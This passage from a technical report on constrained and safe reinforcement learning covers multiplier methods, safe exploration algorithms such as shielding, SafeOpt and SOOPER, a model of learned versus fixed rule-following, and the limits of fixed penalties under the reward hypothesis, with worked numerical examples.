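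The multiplier on falling stopped rising early, once the robot had learned not to fall. The multiplier on tilt rose, then decreased as the robot learned to finish level. The multiplier on a "never" limit can't decrease, because the robot can't fall fewer than zero times and so the signed violation is never negative.

None of five hand-made rewards got the robot to stand up, but training with limits did. One reward was for closeness to the upright pose at the end, and another deducted 0.001 times the distance from that pose at every step. A third rewarded each step's improvement, and the other two rewarded closeness at every step, using different formulas. All five deducted 1 for a fall. To keep the comparison fair, the version with limits used only those on the final pose and on falling.

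Ishihara and colleagues add that they "do not claim that there is no reward function that can achieve this task". The caveat matters because they list one set of weights for each reward, while designers normally adjust the weights. Five reasonable attempts failed where automatic weights worked, but the experiment doesn't show how much tuning a successful reward would have needed.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. They combined multipliers with a method that learns the whole distribution of future totals instead of only the average. A simpler multiplier method reached a similar result more slowly. Proximal policy optimisation with multipliers failed to learn the task, and so did CaT, which takes away future reward after a violation. On a simple pendulum, these two methods failed when the limit applied only at the final step but not when it applied throughout. Limits on the outcome alone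 are easy to state but can give a learner little information before the final step.

With all five kinds of limit, the simulated robot's final tilt averaged less than 0.1 degrees, compared with 4 to 6 degrees when only the pose and falls had limits. Its highest hip speed averaged 1.7 radians per second instead of 3.0. It did not satisfy every limit, since its body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time. Without further training, the real robot then stood up from all 19 starting poses tested, including 9 harder ones.

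Standing up suits this approach because people can define when a robot has done it. Ishihara and colleagues expect difficulty with tasks such as walking as fast as possible, which have no clear point of success. For such tasks, they suggest combining limits with a reward, which makes the problem a CMDP again. A designer could instead require a minimum speed, but would have to guess what the robot can do. If the guess is too low, the robot may walk slower than it could, and if it is too high, the problem becomes infeasible.

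## The case for avoiding violations during learning

A multiplier rises only after an agent has exceeded its limit, and a perceptron changes only after a mistake. This does little harm in a simulator, where a robot can fall ten thousand times, but it is a serious objection to learning from violations in the real world, where a single overdose can kill a patient before the agent has learned to avoid it.

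Researchers who raise this objection work on safe exploration, which means learning in an unknown environment while staying within the limits throughout. Their methods have to predict violations instead of reacting to them, so they need some information on which to base those predictions.

### What the agent has to know beforehand

Suppose an agent faces two identical buttons, one of which destroys it. Whatever algorithm it uses, its first press has a 50% chance of being fatal. It could refuse to press either, but only if it already knows that doing nothing is safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about how the environment behaves.

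How much an agent needs to know before training depends on how strictly it must avoid violations. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with finitely many states and actions. If the agent starts with a policy that stays strictly within the limits, and knows how far within them it stays, the paper's algorithm keeps every policy it tries within the limits with high probability. It can do the same if the agent knows the policy but has to estimate that margin. If the agent knows neither, it violates the limits at first, but the total violation does not grow with the length of training. Such violations may be acceptable if they cause wear on a machine, but not if the first one is fatal.

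The starting policy has to stay *strictly* within the limits because the margin leaves room for exploration. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 10, the known policy has an expected cost of 6, and no policy can incur a cost of more than 20 per episode. An agent that follows an untried policy with probability 2/7, and the known one otherwise, has an expected cost of at most 10. If the known policy's expected cost were exactly 10, giving the untried policy any probability could push the agent over the limit.

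### Shields, masks and cautious measurements

One way to use prior knowledge is to check each action before the agent carries it out. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Designers write the safety rule in temporal logic and supply a simplified model of how the environment can respond. Software works out which actions leave the agent able to obey the rule from then on. During learning, the shield lets those actions through and replaces the others. For the car that needs 25 metres to stop, a shield would have to replace "keep driving" with "brake" while at least 25 metres remained. It can do this on the first drive, but only because the designers' model includes the strength of the brakes.

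In action masking, a simpler related method, the training procedure sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rule forbids the first, the agent chooses the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4.

Both methods need a way to tell which rules apply in the current state, which is hard when the state is an image. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) trains a network to do this. In its Sudoku task, the designers supply the rule that a number may not appear twice in a row or column, but the agent sees only pictures of handwritten digits. After each move, the agent is told whether it broke a rule, and the network gradually learns to read the board from these labels. Because the mask learns from violations, it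 can't prevent the early ones.

Smoothness is another useful kind of knowledge. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), looks for the best setting of a system without testing an unsafe one. Suppose a machine's vibration must stay at or below 10, and engineers know that changing a dial by one unit changes the vibration by at most 4. If the vibration is 6 at dial position 2, every position from 2 to 3 is safe, because the vibration there can't exceed 10. If the reading at 3 is then 7, positions up to 3.75 are also safe. The safe region grows outwards from the starting point in this way. Since real measurements are noisy, SafeOpt uses a statistical model with error bounds (a Gaussian process) and judges safety by the worst value within those bounds.

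The method can't cross an unsafe region, so it will miss any better setting on the far side. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that methods in this family usually handle only a few adjustable numbers and ignore how one decision affects the next. Their algorithm, SOOPER, applies the same caution to sequences of decisions.

### SOOPER: handing over before the budget runs out

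SOOPER starts with a prior policy that is safe but not very good. This policy might come from a simulator or recorded data. The agent tries to learn a better one, and the prior policy can take over if needed.

From experience, the agent also learns a model of the environment that predicts the next state and gives a measure of its own uncertainty, $\sigma(s,a)$. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks, and the uncertainty is how much their predictions differ. The agent uses it to make a pessimistic forecast of future cost:

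$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c_k + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big]$$

The forecast assumes that the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the prior policy from then on. The second term penalizes passing through states where the model's predictions are uncertain. For a large enough $\lambda$, this forecast is at least as high as the true expected cost under any model consistent with the data. Finding the worst of those models directly would be intractable, but an agent can learn this sum by ordinary temporal-difference learning.

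Before each action, the agent adds the forecast to the cost it has already incurred in the episode:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, it carries out the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 25 and there is no discounting. The agent has incurred a cost of 12, and for the next action it forecasts a further cost of 8, plus a margin of 3 for uncertainty. The total is 23, so it goes ahead. A few steps later the cost so far is 16, and the forecast is 7 plus 3. The total is 26, so the prior policy takes over. If more data later reduces the margin from 3 to 1, the total in the same situation will be 24, and the agent can carry on, using more of the same budget.

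The agent improves its policy by practising in the learned model. Each simulated episode ends where the real agent would have to hand control to the prior policy, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If the prior policy would earn 30 and a different route would earn 50 without a handover, the agent learns to take that route. Earlier methods of this type required the designer to tune the size of the final reward.

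This resembles the method that takes away future reward after a violation, except that the trigger is an overrun predicted in simulation. SOOPER therefore still learns from violations, but it is designed to keep them in simulation.

The agent also gets a bonus in simulation for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without this bonus, the agent might settle for the best policy it can currently prove safe and never collect the data needed to prove that a better policy is also safe.

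### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. At the start, the prior policy alone fits the budget. The agent then takes only actions that pass a test, which includes the cost of handing over to the prior policy immediately afterwards, so it can always hand over and stay within the budget. Because the handover is permanent, the forecast of that cost is based on what the agent will actually do afterwards.

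The proof makes several assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The environment, the rewards and the costs vary smoothly, at rates no greater than known constants.
- The environment's dynamics belong to a class of functions of limited complexity, so that the model's error bounds are valid.
- The prior policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the outset, and in every state its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best feasible policy.

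The last assumption is the most demanding, and engineers would find it hard to check for a real machine. If a simulator's errors fall outside its stated bounds, a policy that is safe in the simulator may not be safe on the machine.

The guarantee also covers only the expected cost, so bad luck after a handover can still push an individual episode over the budget. Wendl and colleagues list limits that must hold in particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

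In five simulated tasks, SOOPER used prior policies trained under somewhat different dynamics. Its costs, averaged over batches of 128 episodes, stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five. On each task, it earned about as much reward as the best other method that met the limit, or more. It also met its limits in a task with camera images as input, and in one where the prior policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps.

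In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five runs, the car stayed within the limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. This is better evidence than a simulation because the delays and disturbances were real, although a violation by a small car among tyres is not irreversible.

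### Checking a policy against many models

SOOPER takes the forecast of one average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues argue that such penalties can make an agent too cautious, and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm instead samples many possible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it meets the limit, with a margin, in all of them.

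Suppose the limit is 25 and the margin is 2. A policy with forecast costs of 14, 19 and 24 in three sampled models fails because its highest forecast, 24, is above 23, the limit minus the margin. Its average forecast of 19 would have passed. As data comes in, the algorithm refits the sampled models, their forecasts move closer together, and more policies pass.

The guarantee depends on at least one sample being close to the real environment, and the margin covers the remaining difference. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 samples give a 95% chance that at least one is. If the chance is one in a million, the same confidence takes about 3 million samples. The bound on this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state, so the proof can require a huge number of samples. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

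They also turn exploration into a limit. Each new policy must pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty, and it earns as much reward as it can within that requirement. The algorithm stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because there is then little left to learn. Its final policy is close to the best one reachable from the starting policies through a continuous series of safe changes. As with SafeOpt, the algorithm cannot reach a better policy that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

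In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within its limits throughout learning. A version that checked only the average model broke them in both tasks, which suggests that accounting for uncertainty matters. Vignola and colleagues then used a group of neural networks on a race car, starting from recorded drives. They measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a positive limit allows some contact with the tyres. The car improved on its prior policy and stayed within the limit in three runs, while the version that used only the average cost estimate incurred higher costs.

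### Limiting each update instead

The humanoid and drone controllers of Mestres and colleagues came from a method that needs neither a model of the environment nor a backup policy. It restricts how each training step may change the policy. Let $V$ be the signed violation, the expected cost minus the limit. Robust safe gradient flow chooses the step direction $\xi$ that is closest to the reward gradient while satisfying

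$$\alpha V + \nabla V\cdot \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0$$

The term $\nabla V\cdot\xi$ predicts how fast the step will raise the violation, and $\alpha V$ limits that rise in proportion to the room left. The last term discourages long steps, for which the slope is a less reliable predictor.

For a policy with one parameter, where the reward gradient and the slope of $V$ are both 1, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the step would be 1 without a limit. If the policy is 2 below the limit, the step is 0.73, and if it is 0.2 below, the step is 0.10. If the policy is 0.2 over the limit, the step is −0.11, which moves it back toward the limit.

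Constrained Policy Optimization may use all the room below the limit in a single update, whereas robust safe gradient flow accepts a predicted rise of at most 0.3 if the room is 3 and the step size times $\alpha$ is 0.1. With the same settings, a policy that starts over the limit loses about a tenth of its excess at each update, so roughly 12% remains after 20 updates.

With exact measurements and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit would never leave it. Real training has to estimate costs and gradients from a sample of episodes, so it gets only the weaker guarantee described at the start of the report. Even for that guarantee, the formula from Mestres and colleagues requires about 400 million episodes before every update for a network with 100,000 parameters, assuming gradient estimates between −1 and 1 for each parameter, an error tolerance of 0.1 and a 0.1% chance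 of failure per update. They say that their experiments did not meet this requirement and that the policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

In a squatting task, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. The method was safer than Constrained Policy Optimization and earned more reward. It was also safer than a multiplier method, which earned a similar reward. A fixed penalty did about as well when its weight was right, but the right weight varied between tasks. For the drone, raising the fixed penalties made ordinary training unstable.

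A signal that showed only whether an episode contained any unsafe step tended to stall learning, so Mestres and colleagues used a cost for each step that also rises as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region.

All this training took place in simulation, and the policies then ran on the real robots without further learning. Violations during training could not have damaged anything, so the experiments don't test the method where avoiding violations would matter most.

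### A prohibition cannot discover that it is wrong

People who are willing to allow violations reply that an agent who never breaks a rule never finds out that the rule was a mistake. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine this trade-off in a model of AI agents that repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct.

At each encounter, the environment rewards one of the two actions. Copies of the agent that chose it multiply, and the others disappear. A learning agent keeps count of which action earned the reward. If breaking the rule has gone unrewarded in all $n$ encounters so far, the agent breaks it next time with probability

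$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the agent's initial leaning, as if it had already seen $a$ cases in favour of breaking the rule and $b$ cases against. With $a = b = 1$, its probability of breaking the rule starts at 50% and falls to 1% after 98 encounters, but never reaches zero. Summing the probability over those 98 encounters gives about 4.2 expected violations. This quantifies the original objection that the agent becomes fairly reliable only after several breaches.

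A larger $b$ makes the agent more cautious from the start, and an infinite $b$ is a prohibition. The table covers 139 encounters, with $a = 1$. The middle columns assume the rule is always right. The last column assumes people want the agent to break the rule 5% of the time.

| Initial caution | Expected violations, one copy | Chance that 100 copies never violate | Chance that 100 copies survive if the rule is sometimes wrong |
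|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1$ | 4.5 | below 0.01% | 92% |
| $b = 100$ | 0.87 | below 0.01% | 31% |
| $b = 10{,}000$ | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

If one violation by any copy would end the whole deployment, only agents prohibited from breaking the rule are certain to survive when the rule is right. When the rule is sometimes wrong, these agents die out the first time people want the rule broken, which happens after 20 encounters on average. The very cautious learner does no better, because usually none of its 100 copies takes the rewarded action in time.

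These extinctions follow from the assumption that copies which choose the unrewarded action leave no descendants. Brennan and colleagues show that if some of these copies survive, always following the rule can be the best policy even when people occasionally want an exception. An agent could then obey strictly until the estimated frequency of exceptions passes a threshold. In their model, such an agent can learn about exceptions without breaking the rule, because the outcome reveals which action would have earned the reward. Real agents often don't get this information, but people can notice and remove a bad rule even if the agent can't.

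The reply also applies less to SOOPER than to a fixed prohibition. SOOPER can learn that a route it avoided is safe, because new data lowers its forecast of the cost, but it can't learn that the limit is too strict or that its designers attached a cost to something harmless.

Later training can also undo learned restraint, whereas a prohibition stays in place throughout. Suppose an agent with $a = b = 1$ has seen 100 cases in favour of the rule and then trains in an environment that rewards only task completion. It will probably commit its first violation within 12 encounters, and after 100 encounters it breaks the rule at least half the time. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience can turn against the rule much sooner. With one such learning rule, seven encounters are enough, however long the earlier training lasted.

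Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should choose an approach for each situation. They favour a prohibition or strong initial caution where people agree on the right conduct and violations have serious consequences, and learning where human judgements are uncertain or may change.

### How safety layers affect exploration

Enforcing even a correct rule at every step can slow learning. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that ATACOM, a safety layer that adjusts a robot's actions near a limit, makes exploration less efficient, especially early in training.

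This happens because the original layer shrinks movement away from a limit as well as movement towards it. Suppose a robot near a wall chooses to move 4 units towards the wall and 3 along it, and the layer reduces the movement towards the wall to 0.4. If the robot instead chooses to move 4 units away from the wall, the layer reduces that to 0.4 too. A robot that comes close to a limit therefore tends to stay there.

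Magliano and colleagues changed the layer so that it restrains only movement towards a limit. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 runs per method, robots learned faster with the new layer than with the old one and generally performed better at the end. Violations were usually similar or lower, except in the first stage of training, when the robots moved more freely. The gain is good evidence that the old layer was limiting exploration, but it also means that part of the slowdown came from the layer's design and not from the limits themselves.

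Agents that learn without limits can keep violating constraints after training. In the drone task and one version of air hockey, their final policies did better at the task but still broke the constraints. But in the hardest task, air hockey with a full robot arm, learning without the safety layer failed altogether. Magliano and colleagues attribute this to the missing information about the constraints.

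Action masks can also speed up learning, because the agent doesn't spend time on moves that the rules exclude. Han and colleagues compared their learned mask with six other methods on 16 puzzle tasks. The table gives the final reward and the share of episodes with at least one violation for three of the methods.

| Task | Ordinary training (PPO) | PPO with a multiplier | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
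| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | −5.2, 100% | −5.3, 100% | 2.7, 4.3% |
| ten queens on a chessboard | −0.6, 100% | −1.0, 100% | 1.0, 1.5% |
| Sudoku from images, 5 × 5 | −2.2, 100% | −2.5, 100% | 0.8, 2.5% |

These puzzles favour masks because every move in a solution is permitted and the designers supplied the rules. The mask also made more mistakes at the start, before it had learned to recognise the state of the board.

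In another test, Han and colleagues trained two agents on a single forbidden move. The multiplier method made only that move less likely. The agent with the mask also ruled out three related moves, because it could infer from the rules that they were forbidden for the same reason.

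## Can a fixed reward stand in for a limit?

The theorem on safe value functions shows that a fixed penalty in the reward can replace the limit when an agent must never fail. But many limits allow some violations, and for those there may be no penalty that leads ordinary reward-driven training to the best permitted policy.

### What the reward hypothesis assumes

The reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number, comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals it covers. They describe a goal as a ranking of lotteries. A lottery gives each possible history a probability, and a history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. They prove that some reward reproduces the ranking exactly when it meets five conditions:

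- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the ranking prefers one or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
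- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that a single number for each complete history can reproduce the ranking. The fifth allows the agent to receive this number step by step, as a reward that depends only on the latest step. The factor in the fifth axiom is the discount factor.

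Limits on an expected total can break independence. The delivery robot from the start of the report has a limit of 0.5 expected bumps per shift, so it prefers its careful policy (80 points, 0.4 bumps) to its fast one (100 points, 2 bumps). Suppose it uses either policy on a fifth of its shifts and its slowest policy (60 points, 0.1 bumps) on the rest. It averages 68 points and 0.48 bumps with the fast policy, and 64 points and 0.16 bumps with the careful one. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the robot now prefers the one with the fast policy, which earns more points. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same reversal.

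Continuity fails too. The robot's best permitted mixture has exactly 0.5 bumps, which is the limit, and it ranks above the careful policy, which ranks above the fast one. Adding any share of the fast policy to the best mixture breaks the limit, so no combination of the two is exactly as good as the careful policy.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that this goal is irrational, because if every bump does the same harm, it is odd to reject the fast policy and then welcome it on every fifth shift. The reversal makes more sense if all the shifts share one allowance, such as an insurer's ceiling on claims. Bowling and colleagues conclude only that CMDPs don't always fit their definition of a goal.

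### A policy that no fixed weight singles out

Csaba Szepesvári's post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a small example of the problem. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right otherwise. On the right it can only stay, but on the left it can stay or move. Each move brings two rewards.

| Move | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
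| move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

The agent should earn as much of the main reward as possible while keeping the expected second reward at or above zero. To keep the sums short, only the first step counts (a discount factor of 0). If the agent stays on the left with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

$$V_0 = 0.2 + 0.8(1-p), \qquad V_1 = 0.2 - 0.8(1-p)$$

The limit $V_1 \ge 0$ allows the agent to move at most a quarter of the time, so the best policy stays with probability $p = 0.75$ and earns 0.4. Always moving would earn 1 but break the limit. The only permitted policy that doesn't randomise is always staying, which earns 0.2.

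Suppose the designer instead adds the second reward to the main one with a fixed weight $w$. The agent then maximises

$$V_0 + wV_1 = 0.2(1+w) + 0.8(1-p)(1-w)$$

No weight leads the agent to choose 0.75 in particular. Always moving is best when the weight is below 1, and always staying is best when it is above 1. At exactly 1, $p$ drops out of the formula and every policy scores 0.4, including those that break the limit.

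When the constrained problem requires randomising, no fixed reward for states and actions can make only the correct policies optimal. An ordinary Markov decision process with such a reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, so any reward that makes the constrained solution optimal also makes some wrong policy optimal.

The best policy under a limit also depends on where the agent starts, whereas without limits one policy is best from every starting point. If the agent starts on the left 90% of the time, it should stay there with probability 0.89. If it starts there half the time or less, it can always move.

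A designer might prefer to rule out randomness. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that random decisions are hard to defend, for instance when chance determines what each visitor to a website sees. But requiring a deterministic policy can make the problem much harder. Even checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

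The proof turns the search for a round trip that visits each of $N$ towns once into a problem with limits. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town, with a discount factor of ½, and two limits require its total to equal $1/(1-2^{-N})$. A deterministic policy reaches this total only if it returns home every $N$ moves, which means it visits every town once.

### Dividing time between two rooms

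*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a more practical example, in which a robot monitors two rooms, A and B, joined by a corridor. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor. From the corridor it has to enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or return to the corridor.

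The robot can solve this by tossing a fair coin at every step, so that it spends a third of its time in each place. To get the same behaviour from a fixed reward, a designer might assign 1 to each step in the corridor, $\lambda_A$ to each step in room A and $\lambda_B$ to each step in room B.

| Weights | Behaviour that earns the most |
|---|---|
| both below 1 | return to the corridor whenever possible |
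| $\lambda_A$ above 1 and above $\lambda_B$ | stay in room A forever |
| $\lambda_B$ above 1 and above $\lambda_A$ | stay in room B forever |
| both exactly 1 | anything at all |

When both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the corridor, so the rooms can't each get a third. The optimal multipliers set both weights to exactly 1. Every step then earns the same, so every policy maximises the weighted reward, including both the coin-tossing policy and one that never leaves room A.

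### The right value without the right policy

The optimal multipliers still get one thing exactly right. In the two-state example, the highest weighted score at each weight is as follows.

| Weight | Highest score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 |

Each of these scores is at least as high as the best permitted reward. A permitted policy has a second reward of at least zero, so adding the weighted term can't lower its total. The lowest score is therefore the tightest upper bound on the best permitted reward. Here both are 0.4, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero.

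Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for any CMDP with bounded rewards and a policy that meets every limit with room to spare. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected rewards and costs are weighted sums of these frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is also achieved by some policy.

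This determines the shape of the curve of best possible reward at each limit. Between any two points, the curve never falls below the straight line joining them. There is therefore a straight line that touches the curve from above at the chosen limit, and its slope is the multiplier.

For the delivery robot, the curve is straight between the careful and fast policies. The line with a slope of 12.5 gives the correct best reward, 81.25, but it touches the whole segment, so with a weight of 12.5, the fast policy scores the same as the solution.

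In 2019 the four researchers described the constrained and weighted problems as equivalent, because both trace out the same trade-offs. In 2021 they qualified this, noting that although every solution of the constrained problem maximises the weighted reward at the optimal multipliers, not every policy that maximises the weighted reward solves the constrained problem. The multipliers identify the solution only when a single policy maximises the weighted reward.

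*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, "always rock" does as well as any other strategy, but the opponent could exploit it by switching to paper. In a constrained problem, the multiplier plays the role of the opponent, and the solution is the policy against which no other multiplier would do better.

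Neural networks can represent only some policies, which may create a small gap. Paternain and colleagues bound this gap in proportion to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can match an arbitrary policy. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and multipliers that add up to 1, the gap is at most 2, while the total reward can reach 100. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can also appear when the agent must allow for the worst of several possible environments.

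### Letting the weights keep moving

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the monitoring problem by letting the weights keep changing. During training, the current weights are part of the robot's state, and it practises with many different weights to learn what to do for each. After training, the weights start at zero. At the end of each stretch of time, the weight on a room rises if the robot spent less than a third of the stretch there, and falls if it spent more.

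With the step size used in the test, the weight on room A rises by 0.17 after a stretch with no time in the room and falls by 0.33 after a stretch spent entirely there. The rises and falls balance only if the robot spends a third of its time in room A. The robot kept switching between always leaving the room and always staying. None of these policies was a solution, but averaged over time, the robot spent exactly a third of its time in the room.

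They prove that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability 1 and the average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the step size. The proof requires bounded rewards, at least one policy that meets the limits with a margin, and unbiased estimates of each policy's average rewards.

The robot has to keep updating its weights after training, because freezing them would leave it with one of the extreme policies. An ordinary multiplier method could also run indefinitely, but it has to relearn its behaviour every time the weights cross a threshold. In the same task, the weight on room A passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000. The robot neglected the room in the meantime, which made the temporary violation larger.

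Each weight in this method records how far the robot has fallen behind. As in the method of Yu, Bae and Lee, the reward is a fixed formula, but it applies to a larger state that includes the robot's past compliance.

In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. This is enough when the limit applies to a long-run average, but not when the agent must visit every region within a set period, such as a guard who has to check every room each hour.

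Another option is to save every policy that training produces and pick one at random for each run, but storing thousands of large networks is impractical. For route-planning problems with a known model, *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) finds the optimal multipliers, then all the deterministic policies that score equally well under them, and then the right mixture of those policies.

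*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to other goals. In a convex decision problem, the agent minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Special cases include CMDPs, copying an expert's pattern of visits, and exploring all states as evenly as possible. The paper proves that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies.

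They treat learning as a game in which one player sets the reward and the other improves the policy with any standard algorithm. For even exploration, the first player can set each state's reward to minus the logarithm of its share of the agent's visits so far, apart from a constant. A state with half of all visits then has a reward of 0.7, while one with 1% has a reward of 4.6. The agent goes to neglected states, their rewards fall, and it moves on to others. If both players use suitable algorithms, the average of the agent's policies approaches the solution, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. Reward can therefore be enough for these goals if it changes during learning.

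### When a single model has to meet the limit

In ordinary prediction, a company usually deploys one network, and can't ship it if it is too large for a phone's memory. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements like this. They accept that if the loss and the limits are convex, the constrained solution is one of the minimisers of the loss plus the right fixed penalty, but deep learning problems are rarely convex.

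They illustrate the difficulty with a problem that has one variable:

$$\min_{0\le x\le \pi/2}\ \cos x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x \le \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the solution is $x \approx 0.64$, where the cosine is 0.8. A fixed penalty $c$ changes the objective to $\cos x + c\sin x$. Its graph is an arch, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, where the sine is 1, above the limit of 0.6. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x=0$, which meets the limit but gives a cosine of 1 instead of 0.8. Setting $c$ to 0.75, the multiplier at the true solution, makes that solution the highest point of the arch.

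This failure is worse than in reinforcement learning, because the duality gap isn't zero. The best bound from any weight is 0.4, but the best permitted value is 0.8. Using $x=0$ in 40% of cases and $x=\pi/2$ in the other 60% would give an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4. Randomising in this way would close the gap, as it does for an agent, but a single model can use only one value of $x$.

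In Ramirez and colleagues' tests, an adapting multiplier reached the right $x$ at every limit, but only after they damped its updates. They also note that it's hard to tell in advance whether a real network has a trade-off curve of this shape, because finding out requires solving the constrained problem.

### The cost of finding one penalty

Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes work. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active, by penalising the share of active weights. They tried a low and a high penalty, then repeatedly tested the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

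| Run | Penalty | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.27 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 50.5% |

Ramirez and colleagues stopped after the seventh run because the result was within one percentage point of the target. Earlier work had shown that a multiplier can reach such a target in one run, with its extra calculations adding only 1.6% to the training time. The experiment is less convincing about performance. They say that using too few weights hurts accuracy, but training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs.

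A second test used a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values between 0 and 100, both as fixed penalties and as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the penalties brought the average within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The closest penalty, 2.15, gave an average of 75% and an accuracy of 74%, compared with an accuracy of 84% for the multiplier. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the penalties tested. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, so the test shows mainly that a step size needs less precise tuning than a penalty.

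### Who can see that a requirement has changed

They also argue that stated limits make developers more accountable. Anyone can test whether a classifier meets a requirement to treat two groups equally. If developers replace that requirement with a penalty on unequal treatment, they can later lower the penalty to gain accuracy. That change looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 0% to 3% is a visible decision.

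This is a good reason to state limits publicly, but it doesn't settle how to train the model. A company could publish a limit of 50% active weights, search for a penalty that meets it, and let others check the result. The danger is greatest when the penalty is the only record of what the developers wanted.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit preferences with no natural threshold, and that penalties fit existing software and often work well enough. They also accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially with noisy estimates, and that damping the oscillations adds more settings to tune. Meeting a limit on the training data also doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data, though a penalty has the same weakness. They don't think any of this justifies turning a strict requirement into a trade-off.

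The practical case for penalties is stronger in some reinforcement learning tasks. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which penalty methods found useful policies within the limits and outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization.

### "Never" and "at most this often"

The theorem on safe value functions, under which a large enough fixed penalty always works, differs from the examples above in what the penalty applies to. Ramirez and colleagues do not extend their criticism to penalties that apply only to the amount above a limit. The table shows the delivery robot's scores when it loses points for every bump, and when it loses 20 points per expected bump *above* the limit of 0.5.

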